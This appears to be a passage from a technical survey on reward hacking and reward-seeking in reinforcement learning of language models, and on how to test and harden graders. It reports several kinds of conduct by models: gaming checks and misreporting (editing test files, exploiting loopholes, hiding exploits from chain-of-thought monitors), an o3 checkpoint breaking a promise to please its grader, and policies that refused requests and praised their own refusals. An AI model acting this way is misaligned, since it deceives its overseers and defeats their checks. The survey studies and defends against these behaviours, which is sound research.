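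Their argument starts from how much a monitor can gain by reading the reasoning. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the final output and $Y$ the trait that the monitor is looking for, such as cheating on a test. The mutual information $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the trait beyond what the prompt already does. If $\delta$ is the improvement in accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning over one that reads only the prompt, then

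$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

If the reasoning reveals nothing about the trait, no monitor can gain anything from reading it. If it reveals 0.02 nats of information about the trait, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

Measuring this quantity would require knowing which outputs have the trait. Anwar and colleagues instead reward $I(O;Z \mid X)$, the information that the reasoning carries about the output, which needs no labels. For each response $i$ in a group of 16, they estimate it as

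$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)\right)$$

The first term is high if the answer is likely after the model's own reasoning, and the second is high if it is also likely after the reasoning in the other attempts. Suppose the answer "nine bags" has a probability of 0.9 after the model's own reasoning but only 0.3 on average over the group. The estimate is then $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The researchers adjust the estimate for output length, cap it, and add it to the task reward.

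Anwar and colleagues tested the bonus on tasks with deliberate flaws. In one, Qwen 7B worked on hard math problems with a checker that accepted both the right answer and any negative number. A monitor read the chain of thought for signs of cheating, and its verdict counted towards the reward. The model learned to fool the monitor when trained without the bonus, and did so less when trained with it. Other tasks involved writing programs and translating theorems into Lean. The researchers report that across several tasks the bonus kept the reasoning informative even under training against a monitor. It could match a method that rewarded the model directly whenever the monitor reached the correct verdict, which requires knowing the correct verdict for every response. They also found that a separate round of training with the bonus could restore informative reasoning in a model that had lost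 it.

The bonus does not make the reasoning correct. In one example, a model trained with it concludes that half of a melting snowball remains and answers 1/2, when the right answer is 1/5. The reasoning still shows where the answer came from, which is all a monitor needs here. The bonus also disappears when every attempt makes the same answer equally likely, so it has the least effect on problems the model answers consistently.

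Reasoning can reveal more about a model's output without revealing more about the unwanted trait. Anwar and colleagues guarantee that monitoring won't get worse only if training adds relevant information to the reasoning and never removes any, and they acknowledge that real training may not work this way. A model could even earn the bonus by copying its answer into its reasoning, though they did not see this happen. Their theory also assumes that the trait shows in the final output, as a hard-coded answer or a vacuous theorem does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an intention that the model never acts on or one that leaves no trace in the output.

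## Whether a model comes to aim at the grader itself

Training can reinforce padding and stock sentences even in a model that has no representation of a grader, because these narrow habits happened to score well. Training could also produce a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model gives an even number.

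### Habit or aim

A model that writes a phrase out of habit and one that aims to satisfy the grader can produce identical text as long as the grader stays the same. Suppose a model has learned to answer every problem with "Thought process:", and its developers switch to a judge that rejects the phrase. If the model has only a habit, it will keep writing the phrase until further training weakens the habit. A reward-seeking model could stop as soon as it learned about the new judge, without further training, and write whatever it believed the judge would accept.

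The right fix depends on whether a model exploits the grader out of habit or because it seeks reward. Correcting the grader and training for longer should remove a habit. A reward-seeking model would also behave well under a corrected grader, but only while it believed that the grader was checking its behaviour and would detect bad behaviour. On any test that rewards good behaviour, it would look the same as a model that does what its developers intend.

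### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

An obvious way to measure reward-seeking is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models can recognize this as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treated a false claim as fact.

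A model's response to a single false belief isn't enough to show that it aims at the grader. If a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python), it may start using them because it assumes that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using them.

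The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with comprehensions from the first copy and $R_2$ the share from the second. The measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. If the shares are 80% and 50%, $\Delta$ is $\log 4 - \log 1$, or about 1.4. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a share is close to 0% or 100%.

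The team also used the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between two styles of error handling. None of these choices has a right answer. The team set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how a model behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

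To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well.

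### How o3 changed during training

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of parties and two directions.

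Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so a general increase in responsiveness to documents about authority cannot fully explain the change. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises and coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

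The promise task also allowed a test with higher stakes. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the job by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

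| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the job | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the original early checkpoint, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between two copies of the same checkpoint is therefore more informative than either rate alone. On a second task, which tempts the model to falsify a report to regulators, this difference was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

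In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model writes that the leadership treats deception as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest refusal, so it makes the promise and breaks it. Such explicit reasoning is a poor measure by itself, because on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about graders at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

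Models that had learned to cheat on tests also followed the grader's preferences more than their original versions did. Redwood Research trained two models on programming tasks, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. In the use of comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so that habit alone can't explain why the models changed their Python style to suit the grader.

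### Limits of the document method

All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run. Most of the tasks were short, and the models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts while working, especially on complex tasks. Something outside the comparison, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. Differences in how convincing the documents were could also favour one party. Højmark and colleagues argue that such differences can't explain a trend across checkpoints, because every checkpoint read the same documents. Later checkpoints might have absorbed them better, but the team checked and concluded that this didn't account for the increase.

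The method took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so negative results are hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to reveal it. Either way, the o3 result isn't yet a general finding about reinforcement learning.

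### Understanding the tests before cheating

A model can aim at a grader only if it can predict what the grader will accept. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how this ability develops. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole is that the tests accept an object defined to be equal to anything it is compared with. To check whether programs worked, they used a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

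At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass such tests despite being wrong. Two other models scored the answers. The abilities appeared in this order:

| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
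| Explains how a wrong solution could pass | 103 |
| Hacks in at least a quarter of responses | 164 |

The table shows only that the model understood the exploit before using it *frequently*, not before first using it. In the paper's example, the model already returns the always-equal object at step 40 and believes that this solves the problem. By step 140, it says that the object only imitates a correct answer and that the tests will still accept it. So the model may have picked up the trick as a narrow habit and understood it later.

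A model's understanding also helped predict how often it would hack later. Beigi and colleagues combined the three measures into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model answered all three questions well. Among checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of responses, those with a high score hacked in 37% of responses 20 steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of responses but had a low score reached only 25%.

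The researchers next changed the tests partway through training to close two of the three loopholes, and hacking shifted to the one that remained. The model may have adapted to the new tests, or it may have had three separate habits, two of which were no longer rewarded. Its explanations of the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit increased, which slightly favours adaptation. A stricter test would be whether the model finds a new loophole after all three are closed.

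In another run, the researchers switched to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% of responses to 3%, while the combined score stayed at about 0.73. The model could still explain the exploits but had mostly stopped using them, so the score measures an ability rather than an aim. When the incomplete tests returned, hacking rose to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The retained knowledge may have sped this up, but so may the few responses that still hacked, because training could reinforce them.

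Larger models had higher combined scores and hacking rates. By the end of training, these were 0.10 and 8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.62 and 48% at 7 billion, and 0.78 and 65% at 14 billion. This suggests that a model needs a certain size before it learns to exploit the tests. The increase from 7 to 14 billion is harder to interpret because the 0.62 is for a base model, whereas the 14-billion model had also been trained to follow instructions. The 7-billion model with that training reached 0.74, so size may explain little of the difference in score.

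Base models from three families gave similar results at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 with instruction training had the highest combined score of these models, 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of responses. This is further evidence that a model can understand an exploit without always using it.

### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a way to make such arguments quantitative. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it in several training setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training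 favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each update on a task where a strategy works raises that strategy's odds by 1%. Reward-seeking works on every task, so its odds grow by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. A trick that works on only one kind of task gains only from updates on that kind:

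| Kinds of task | Updates for each kind | Growth of a local trick | Growth of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 145 times | 21,000 times |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 times | 21,000 times |

If reward-seeking starts 1,000 times rarer than the trick, it must grow 1,000 times as much as the trick to become equally common. With two kinds of task, it grows only about 145 times as much, so the trick remains more common. With 100 kinds, it grows about 19,000 times as much and becomes more common than the trick.

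*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in training lets it dominate, and the variety required follows roughly a power law in the starting probability. Both calculations depend on how well reward-seeking transfers between tasks. If a model has to learn separately what each grader rewards, reward-seeking loses much of its advantage.

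Variety also doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work when graders are accurate, because solving the problem works everywhere too. Reward-seeking scores higher only where graders make mistakes that a model can predict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training could favour, and that it is far from certain any will arise. One possible countermeasure is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that it can score well without disobeying its instructions.

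### From test suites to graders of reasoning

These studies mainly concern graders that score something other than reasoning. Beigi and colleagues used program tests as the reward, and so did Redwood for the models that learned to cheat. The documents given to o3 described graders of code style and task completion. For the results to carry over to graders of reasoning, a model would first have to learn something about the grader that reads its reasoning. Programming tasks often provide clues, such as a test file that the model can open. The prompt usually contains no sign of a PRM, so the model can learn about it only through training updates.

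For a model to come to aim at the grader, doing so would also have to earn more reward than a local habit. In most of the PRM experiments, the model trained on one kind of problem with a single grader and could earn a high score with an empty sentence. Such a model has little to gain from a more general strategy. Exploiting a PRM also seems to take less understanding than exploiting a test suite. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Beigi's study hardly learned to hack its tests, while a general Qwen model of the same size quickly learned to exploit two different PRMs.

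The policies that refused requests and then praised their own refusals look more like models aiming at a judge. But if the judges they fooled share a weakness, a fixed habit would have fooled them just as well.

The conditions for reward-seeking seem more likely in the training of large commercial models, where the tasks are varied and some graders may read the reasoning. Such training might remove sentences about pleasing the grader but leave the tendency to please it, as with other penalized thoughts. Even in Beigi and colleagues' experiments, where only the tests determined the reward, the chain of thought left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that direct questions revealed.

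The document method could test this directly because it measures behaviour and doesn't rely on the model's self-reports. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader of its reasoning prefers short steps and users prefer long ones, and teach another copy the reverse. They could repeat this at several stages of training with a PRM. If step length followed the grader's supposed preference more closely at later stages, a fixed habit of writing short or long steps couldn't explain the change.

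## How to test a grader and limit the harm

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of marked responses is easy to measure, but it is a poor predictor of what happens when a model trains on the grader.

A good average can hide a serious weakness in a grader, and a single weakness is enough for a policy to exploit during training. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight general reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit a grader. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but each had at least one weak category. When the alteration removed hedging, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time.

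Benchmarks also count every wrong ranking equally, although some do little harm. Training discourages any response that scores below the policy's average, so it hardly matters how a grader ranks two such responses. Suppose the average is 0.5. If a grader gives a bad response 0.4 and a good one 0.3, the ranking is wrong, but training discourages both. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, training reinforces both, and the bad one more strongly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes ignoring errors like the first when measuring a grader's accuracy. In tests with 13 graders, this adjusted accuracy usually predicted a model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation stayed below 0.4.

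A reward can also rank responses correctly and still train a model badly. In the same paper, a small Qwen model had to meet two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one if it got half credit for each, but it could learn both if it was rewarded only for meeting both. Step scores also give partial credit, so they could hold a model back in the same way.

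### Trial training

A more direct test is to train a small model on the grader's score alone and compare that score with ground truth as training proceeds. Searching for text that raises the grader's scores takes less compute, but it can't replace this test. When Tiwari and colleagues ran such a search on the Qwen grader, the best 100 tokens they found lowered its average score on new problems from 0.287 to 0.245. Yet in training, the same grader gave full marks to a stock sentence within 100 updates. The search could only add text to flawed solutions, whereas the model being trained could leave out the solution altogether.

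A reasonable trial would go as follows:

1. Choose problems with known answers, of which the small model already solves a fair share.
2. Train the model on the grader's score, keeping the answers out of the reward.
3. At regular intervals, have the model solve a separate set of problems, and record both the average score and the share of right answers.
4. Train a second copy on answer checks for comparison.
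5. Continue for longer than the real training run will last.
6. Read the highest-scoring responses, and reword some of them to see how much of the score depends on phrasing.

The separate set must be large enough to reveal a real fall in accuracy. If a model solves about half the problems, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 problems and about 2 with 500. The checks must also be frequent. In one run that Cheng and colleagues describe, rewards and accuracy collapsed within five updates, after 360 without trouble.

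Failing the trial is stronger evidence than passing it, because a small model may not find an exploit that a larger one will. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a conventional PRM lasted several hundred updates with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy but fewer than 50 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For general reward models, *RewardBench 2* similarly recommends that developers apply the top-ranked model's recipe in their own setup, not just download the model.

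### Warning signs

The clearest warning of reward hacking is a grader score that rises while accuracy stalls or falls. If the score estimates the chance of a right answer, the average score should roughly equal the share of right answers, so the gap between them measures the problem. With other graders, you can compare only the trends.

Some signs of reward hacking are visible without an answer key. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two kinds of PRM, and rewards rose as accuracy fell. The responses became very long and repetitive. A repeat score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often short sequences of words recur, came close to 1.

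| Sign | Possible hack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or longer responses | Padding, or splitting steps | The model has learned to work more carefully |
| Fewer steps or shorter responses | Merging steps, or giving an empty answer | The model has become more concise |
| More repetition | Repeating steps that score well | The model is checking its work |
| Nearly identical responses to one problem | A stock reply | The model solves the problem reliably |
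| A sudden jump in the score | A newly found exploit | The model has learned the required format |

None of these signs is conclusive, so a developer should treat them as reasons to read the responses. A hack can also leave these signs unaffected. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without access to a loophole and found that the length of the reasoning and the models' distance from their starting point changed in much the same way in both.

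### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues developed a test called TRACE to detect hacks that the written reasoning hides. It assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that cheats should be able to earn the reward before it has done much reasoning. The test has five steps:

1. Take a response and cut its chain of thought at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
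2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model must answer at once.
3. Score the answers with the reward used in training. In mathematics, the researchers averaged five answers at each cut.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if this area exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

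If $\bar{R}(c)$ is the average reward after a fraction $c$ of the reasoning, the TRACE score is

$$\int_0^1 \bar{R}(c)\,dc$$

A model scores about 0.2 if it can't answer correctly until the last fifth of its reasoning, and 1 if it can earn the reward from the start.

The researchers planted loopholes in math and coding tasks. In one math task, the right answer appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number. One prompt began with "0." and asked how many carrots a horse could earn on a chessboard. In its reasoning, the model reached 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0. In another task, the checker accepted any negative number, so a model could solve the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. A monitor would find little to notice in reasoning like this.

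TRACE outperformed two Qwen2.5 monitors that read the full reasoning, beating a 72-billion-parameter model by over 65% in mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter model by over 30% in coding. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. With leaked programs, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. An F1 score of 0.6 still means many misclassified responses, and newer monitors may do better.

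False alarms are likely whenever a model can answer without its written reasoning. A capable model might solve the pencil problem in a single pass and then write out the four steps anyway, which would give it a high TRACE score without cheating. Multiple-choice questions also cause false alarms because the model can guess. Training may also teach a model to keep writing after it can already give the answer, which raises all its scores. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this increase on clean problems and adjusting the threshold, but they haven't tested the adjustment. TRACE can also miss cheating if the model was already cheating before training, because the threshold is then too high.

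TRACE also misses exploits that take substantial work, but a monitor can catch those more easily, so the two methods complement each other. When the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a calculation that led to it, the model had to write out the calculation, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect it. Penalizing high TRACE scores in training would probably teach the model to hide its exploit until the end of its reasoning.

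The researchers also present TRACE as a way to discover unknown loopholes. They divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the leaked answers, but the prompt had already told it that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

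All the loopholes in these experiments concerned final answers or programs. When a PRM scores the reasoning itself, cutting the reasoning changes the text being scored, so a high score after a cut doesn't mean the same thing. Trial training is the better-supported test for graders of reasoning.

### Tying step rewards to the final answer

Once a test has exposed a weakness, developers can change how the grader learns. Zhang and colleagues propose Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains the step scores to add up to a prediction of the final result. Let $h(t)$ be the grader's estimate of the chance that step $t$ goes wrong, given that every earlier step was right. The chance that a solution of $T$ steps contains no wrong step is then

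$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

Lightman and colleagues had also multiplied step scores, but their PRM learned to score each step separately. CRM trains the product itself to be high for solutions with right answers and low for the others. For wrong solutions, it also learns to locate the first bad step. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = \log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

In the pencil problem, a step with a 5% chance of being wrong scores −0.05, while a false subtraction with $h = 0.9$ scores −2.3. No step can score above 0, so padding can't raise the total.

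Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. Averaged over their six math benchmarks, the results were:

| Reward | Answer checks in training? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PRM | No | 36.9% |
| PURE (minimum step score) | No | 42.2% |
| CRM | No | 48.5% |
| Answer checks alone | Yes | 43.7% |
| PRIME (a grader retrained during the run) | Yes | 44.5% |
| PURE | Yes | 46.7% |
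| CRM | Yes | 49.7% |

The model trained with CRM and no answer checks beat the model trained with answer checks alone on all six benchmarks. A large part of its average lead comes from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems and the other model solved 9. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 4.9 points to 3.2. The CRM grader still needed known answers and step labels in its own training data. Its choices among 128 solutions were right 56.6% of the time when it was trained with all the labels that mark the first wrong step, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 38.2% with none.

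Zhang and colleagues derive CRM's reward from potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee concerns the original reward, and there is no original reward without answer checks. The model then maximizes $\log S(T)$, the log of the grader's estimate of success, so any errors in that estimate also affect the reward. A reply such as "Thank you." could earn close to the maximum of 0 if the grader detected no errors in it. The formula allows this kind of collapse, although it didn't happen in the reported runs.

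### Weighting steps by attention

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, keep the PRM fixed and change how its scores combine. They object to the minimum because one detour can decide the score of an otherwise good solution. Their rule first adds a bonus for early steps to each step score $p_i$, counting from $i = 0$:

$$Q_i = p_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{i+1}}$$

For each step $i$, it then computes a weighted average of all the steps' scores, in which step $j$ has a weight proportional to $e^{Q_iQ_j/T}$, with $T = 0.3$. The final reward is the mean of these averages divided by $\ln(n+e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps. The division discourages padding. A hundred filler steps with scores of 0.5 get a reward of about 0.11, while four good steps with scores of 0.9 get 0.47.

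However, the weights are larger for early steps and for steps that score well, so a late mistake hardly counts. An attempt that goes wrong halfway, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, has a weighted average of about 0.87, compared with 0.9 if all four steps had scored 0.9. A plain average would be 0.55 and the minimum 0.2. The rule also favours very short replies. "Thank you." with a score of 0.8 would get about 0.61, more than a perfect four-step solution.

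Training still improved a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 and from 84.6% to 88.0% on a set of MATH problems, for $38. The model's average AIME response shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. In a comparison on another small model, attention weighting gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than the minimum, mean or maximum.

The grader was the small Skywork PRM, whose scores Tiwari and colleagues had found easy to inflate. The results probably differed because Li and colleagues also checked final answers and gave those checks the largest weight (4, against 3 for the PRM and 1 for correct formatting). On problems the model can solve, an empty reply therefore earns less than a correct answer. Li and colleagues credit their attention rule with reducing reward hacking, but every version they compared had this protection. They also count higher PRM scores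 as evidence of better reasoning, which is circular when the model has trained on those scores.

### Retraining the grader with the policy

A fixed grader can't learn from the exploits that a policy discovers. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), keeps updating the grader without anyone having to label steps. It relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The grader there is a language model $\pi_\phi$, which scores a response $y$ by how much likelier it makes the text than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The logarithm of this ratio splits into one term for each token or step:

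$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Training makes the sum of the terms high for responses with correct answers and low for the rest. The individual terms then serve as step rewards. Adding the step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve results further.

According to the model page for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the policy and the grader start from the same model. In each round, the policy writes responses, and both the grader and an answer check score them. The grader then trains on the answer check's results, and the policy trains on the combined rewards. If an exploit leads to wrong answers, the grader should soon learn to score it lower.

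PRIME improved on its starting model by an average of 15.1%, but that figure includes the effect of its answer checks. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PRIME scored less than a point higher than answer checks alone. Like answer checks, PRIME isn't designed to penalize a bad argument that reaches a right answer.

*RL Tango* (2025) describes TANGO, which retrains a generative grader. The grader writes a judgment of every step and a final verdict, and it earns a reward when the verdict agrees with the answer check. It gets one update for every three policy updates. At first, nearly all the policy's solutions were wrong, so the grader learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer.

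After 200 updates, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1% on five math benchmarks with TANGO and 37.0% with answer checks alone. A smaller experiment tested whether retraining the verifier mattered. It used two 1.5-billion-parameter models, a policy that joined the last letters of several words and a verifier that graded its work. The policy did best when both models trained. When the verifier stayed fixed, the policy made no progress for 20 updates and finished behind a policy trained on answer checks alone, so a poor fixed verifier was worse than none, at least on this simple task.

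Retraining may not fully explain the main result. The verifier's share of the policy's advantage started at 10% and shrank to 0.1%, so the policy had little to gain from exploiting the verifier late in training. The small share may also explain why the policy didn't merge its steps, even though TANGO's step reward has the same form as the one in *ScalePRM* that led a policy to write whole solutions as a single step.

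The paper also argues that sampling the verdicts makes them harder to exploit because it makes the rewards partly random, but sampling does not remove any systematic error.

TANGO's verifier learned to find errors without step labels, but it scored only 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels. Like PRIME, TANGO needs the answer to every training problem.

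### Using several graders

Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining graders with different strengths, though they didn't test this. It might help because different tricks worked on their two graders, elaborate wrong arguments on one and an empty sentence on the other. If a response had to score well with both graders, each trick would probably work less well.

The benefit of adding a second grader depends on how much the two graders' errors overlap. Suppose each grader accepts every right response and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, 9% of wrong responses pass both. For a model that solves 3% of its problems, the share of accepted responses that are right then rises from about 9% with one grader to about 26% with two. If the graders make the same errors, the second grader doesn't raise this share. The policy will also drift towards responses that both graders wrongly accept,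 so overlap on ordinary responses is likely to understate the problem. Averaging the scores gives weaker protection than taking the lower one, because a very high score from one grader can make up for a low score from the other.

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of general reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which supports modest expectations for graders of reasoning.

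If developers know what a grader overrates, they can also correct its scores directly. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, found a process reward model (PRM) that gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They used sparse autoencoders to find patterns in the PRM's internal activity typical of overrated steps. Their method estimates each step's score with such a pattern present and with it absent, then averages the two. A step that scores 0.95 with the pattern and 0.35 without it would get 0.65. The adjusted scores were better for choosing among solutions from a fixed model. If they were used in training, the policy could still learn to exploit a pattern that nobody has identified.

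### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clip, Delta or the minimum step score | Padding | Overrated steps, and empty answers with Clip or the minimum |
| Answer checks on some problems | Empty answers | Right answers from bad reasoning |
| Strict format rules | Appended problems | Any exploit that fits the format |
| CRM | Step scores unrelated to the final result | Errors in the grader's prediction |
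| Attention weighting with a length penalty | Long, unproductive reasoning | Late mistakes, very short replies |
| PRIME or TANGO | Exploits that appear during training | Right answers from bad reasoning |
| Several graders | Weaknesses of a single grader | Errors the graders share |
| Correcting scores for known patterns | Overrated style | Patterns nobody has found |
| Rubrics or formal proof checkers | Right answers from bad reasoning | Incomplete rubrics, wrong formal statements |

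### When there is no answer key

Many of these remedies need known correct answers, which some tasks lack. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* covers graders that learn from a model's own evaluations or from agreement between several prompts. These graders need fewer labels, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

A small amount of human marking is the most useful substitute. People could mark 100 randomly chosen responses at each stage of training and compare their verdicts with the grader's. The standard error of the human acceptance rate would be at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a grader that accepts 95% of responses when people accept 60%. They should also read some of the highest-scoring responses, since exploits will be most common there.

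Developers can also do a trial run of the whole procedure on math problems, keeping the answers out of training and using them afterward to find when the score stopped tracking accuracy. The real run should stop well before that point, although a different task may go wrong sooner. A second grader whose scores don't affect the reward can help detect problems during training. If its scores fall while the first grader's rise, something is probably wrong. Rising scores from both don't rule out a problem, because the graders may share a weakness.

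When even a small sample of human marks is unavailable, it is safer to use the grader only to choose among a few responses from a fixed model. The grader will still make mistakes, but no model will be trained on them.
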